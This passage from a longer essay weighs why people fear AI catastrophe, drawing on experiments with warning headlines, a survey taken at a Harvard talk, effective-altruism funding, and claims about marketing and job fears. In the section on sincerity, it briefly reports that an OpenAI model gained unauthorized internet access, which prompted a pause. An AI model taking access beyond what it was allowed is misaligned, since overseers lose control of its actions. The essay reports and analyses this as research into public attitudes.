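Warnings are easier to study than the other explanations, because a researcher can show them to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group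 read nothing.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single point. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such warnings make people care less about present harms, as critics of the 2023 pause letter feared. In the first experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after the correction. This was the best evidence for the critics, but the third and largest experiment did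 not replicate it. The difference there was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

So the critics were probably wrong about ordinary readers. The experiments didn't test their claim on politicians, editors and grant-makers, who have limited time, space and money to divide between problems, so the critics may still be right about them.

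Longer texts can have larger effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a "Doomsday" group of 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Their view of AI's effect on society worsened. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, finding the answers about 147,000 times more probable if reading the articles changed views than if it didn't.

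The readers also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Some of that change could come from the questions about testing, because they were different before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. The data were too weak to show whether reading the articles had changed views on loss of control.

The most dramatic result comes from a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose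 from 50 to 70 percent.

The change in the median makes the evening sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four of the 89 people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

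How much people already knew made a large difference:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This would be expected if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject, so the survey can't show how ordinary newcomers would respond. Only two experts lowered their estimates, although they made up 20 percent of the expert group.

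The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, or because an hour spent thinking about any disaster makes it seem more likely. They answered right after the talk, and nobody checked whether they felt the same a month later. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results, so the speaker helped assess his own talk. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone could give a high figure and still expect governments to prevent the disaster.

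None of these studies tested whether it matters that the warnings came from respected specialists. To do that, a researcher would have to give the same warning to two groups and tell only one of them that it came from someone like Hinton. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Reading more about AI safety might make experts more concerned, but those who are already concerned also have more reason to read about it.

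Outside experiments, warnings have had less visible effects. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed people shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023, and most disagreed with "I worry that AI will take over the world". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the statement and the pause letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. However, searches measure curiosity, and people can accept a warning without looking it up.

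Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI policy. In October 2025 their team asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked might still persuade some people. But the result fits the earlier finding that many voters who think extinction is likely leave AI out of their top issues, so a warning can convince people of a danger without making them do much about it.

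Fiction seems an even weaker explanation. In Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition to them, and neither did asking people beforehand which science fiction films they had seen. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if they answered the film questions first, but they were a small minority. In an experiment by Appel and others, people who watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role gained a clearer understanding of such robots, which is different from fearing them. Films also don't explain well why fear rose after 2015, because *The Terminator* had been famous for thirty years by then.

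### Money and networks

Many people who worry about AI belong to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the movement helped turn AI safety into a field. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on forums about making them safe. In their account, four activities hold the field together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and cash-prize competitions. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, where they can influence debates.

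Funding and organization help explain the public letters of 2015, 2023 and 2025 in a way that better machines can't. The letters came from two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and such campaigns need money for conferences, grants and staff. A network can also make agreement look more impressive than it is, because signatories who got an idea from the same forum haven't each judged it independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

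Still, the worry usually came before the money. Yudkowsky had turned from trying to hasten superintelligence to fearing it by about 2003. Musk had read Bostrom and begun issuing warnings before he gave his $10 million in 2015. The Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, became a large new source of money in 2022 but closed after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year. Pew recorded its 14-point jump in public concern soon afterward. Grants can take years to have an effect, so the money may still have played a role, but public concern did not rise in step with it.

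Some critics think donors have also influenced the evidence about what specialists believe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to answer them because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He particularly disliked being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI might cause extinction.

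Grace replied that her colleagues hold more varied beliefs than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the argument that AI will cause extinction. Dietterich's complaint is a reason for some caution, because the survey would overstate concern if many sceptics refused as he did. But respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, and donor influence does not easily explain that.

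This explanation needs an estimate of how many people would have worried about AI without the field. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the field works but don't provide that estimate.

### Fear as marketing

The Wire Science asks why the people who profit from AI lead the warnings about it. One of its answers is that talking about a hypothetical danger costs companies much less than dealing with the harm they already do. A critic quoted by Moneywise argues that fear makes workers anxious instead of angry, so they don't organize. He also argues that a company that really believed it could destroy civilization would stop building until it could guarantee safety.

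Companies can gain from fear of AI, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. Bareis studied how chatbots became so hyped between November 2022 and August 2024, using company websites, statements by well-known Silicon Valley figures and *New York Times* articles. Companies and their leaders help shape how people discuss AI.

Marketing is a weak explanation for the fear itself because the fear came first. Wiener issued his warnings without having machines to sell, while IBM and other computer companies spent the 1950s and 1960s assuring everyone that computers were harmless. Businesses usually want their customers calm, so critics need to explain why the same commercial interest now produces the opposite message. If the warnings were an advertising campaign, they also worked poorly, since most Americans now distrust the leaders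 of AI companies and want the companies to slow down.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than speeches. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received shares. Neither had an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, though Coxon still owned part of OpenAI and both men got much attention. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed valuable work, but they are weaker evidence. The longest one with a published end date lasted 11 days, and even a company that cared only about its reputation would want to pause and investigate after its model gained unauthorized internet access. Sincere leaders may still reject the critic's demand to stop altogether because they believe rivals would carry on without them.

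People can believe a warning and profit from it. Commercial interest probably affects when company leaders speak and which remedies they prefer, but it doesn't explain why Hawking, Russell and Bengio agreed with them.

### Distrust and fear for jobs

In the CBS News poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, similarly reports that people who felt their work was threatened had more negative attitudes. It also reports that some Americans were uneasy about AI in the hands of companies they didn't trust, such as Facebook.

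Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, measured several of these attitudes at once. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 American adults how concerned they were, from 1 to 7, about eight possible results of AI, including lost jobs, conscious robots, and faked photos and audio clips meant to influence an election. People also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators should have freedom to innovate. Allowing for education, income, party and other factors, each extra point of agreement went with 0.17 points less concern. Between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters, that makes

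$$6\times 0.17\approx 1\ \text{point}$$

which is a substantial gap on a seven-point scale. Trust in science had an effect of the same size. None of the eight items was about people losing control of AI, however, so this is evidence about unease in general.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as part of a system that already treats them badly. In their surveys of five countries in June 2025, poorer people worried more about AI, and 42 percent of respondents thought developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. However, Palm and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were slightly more concerned, after adjusting for trust and other attitudes. Poverty may therefore increase concern mainly by making people less trusting, if it does so at all.

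All these findings are correlations. Fear for jobs could make people fear AI in general, but people who already dislike AI could also be more willing to believe it will take jobs, and anxious people may worry about both.

Changes over time are slightly more informative. Adults under 30 became much more likely to expect job losses in 2026, and also more negative about AI. Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026, even though the public overall increasingly expected AI to cut jobs. This pattern makes sense if people worry mostly about their own careers, because many in the older group will soon retire.

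But fear for jobs doesn't necessarily lead to fear of losing control. In 1971, 71 percent of Canadians expected computers to cause unemployment, but few seem to have feared a machine takeover. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups. The articles in the Doomsday experiment worsened people's view of AI's effect on society but apparently didn't change their expectations about AI replacing workers. Stephen Hawking's fear of AI probably didn't come from worry about his own job.

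### Which explanations fit together

Better machines and persuasive warnings aren't really rivals, because each makes the other more effective. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that people would lose control of human-level AI. If they also think there is a 10 percent chance of such AI in their lifetime, they face a danger of

$$0.1\times 0.2=2\%$$

Someone who thinks advanced AI is 10 percent likely to arrive, and that people would then have a 20 percent chance of losing control of it, faces an overall risk of 2 percent by their own estimates. If better machines lead them to raise the chance of arrival to 90 percent, the overall risk becomes 18 percent, even though they have heard no new argument about control. A warning that then doubles their estimate of losing control to 40 percent would add another 18 points. The same warning would have added only two points before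 the machines improved.

Bengio described his own change of mind in a similar way. The same idea may also explain why Wiener persuaded so few of his colleagues with an argument much like the one Hinton accepted 63 years later. Donors and advocates fit this account too, because they kept the argument in circulation when people saw little reason in existing machines to take it seriously.

Distrust and fear of job losses probably explain public attitudes better than expert ones. They can account for hostility to AI among people who have never heard of Good or Bostrom, and for the public's preference for messages about work and children. Marketing may also have had a minor influence, but AI companies could not have invented the fear of losing control of AI, because it existed before they did.

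The effects of better machines and more prominent warnings on public attitudes are almost impossible to separate, because GPT-4 and the best-known warnings all came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Monmouth's question about human survival helps only a little. The worry it measured had grown before the 2023 warnings, but the increase could have come at any time since 2015.
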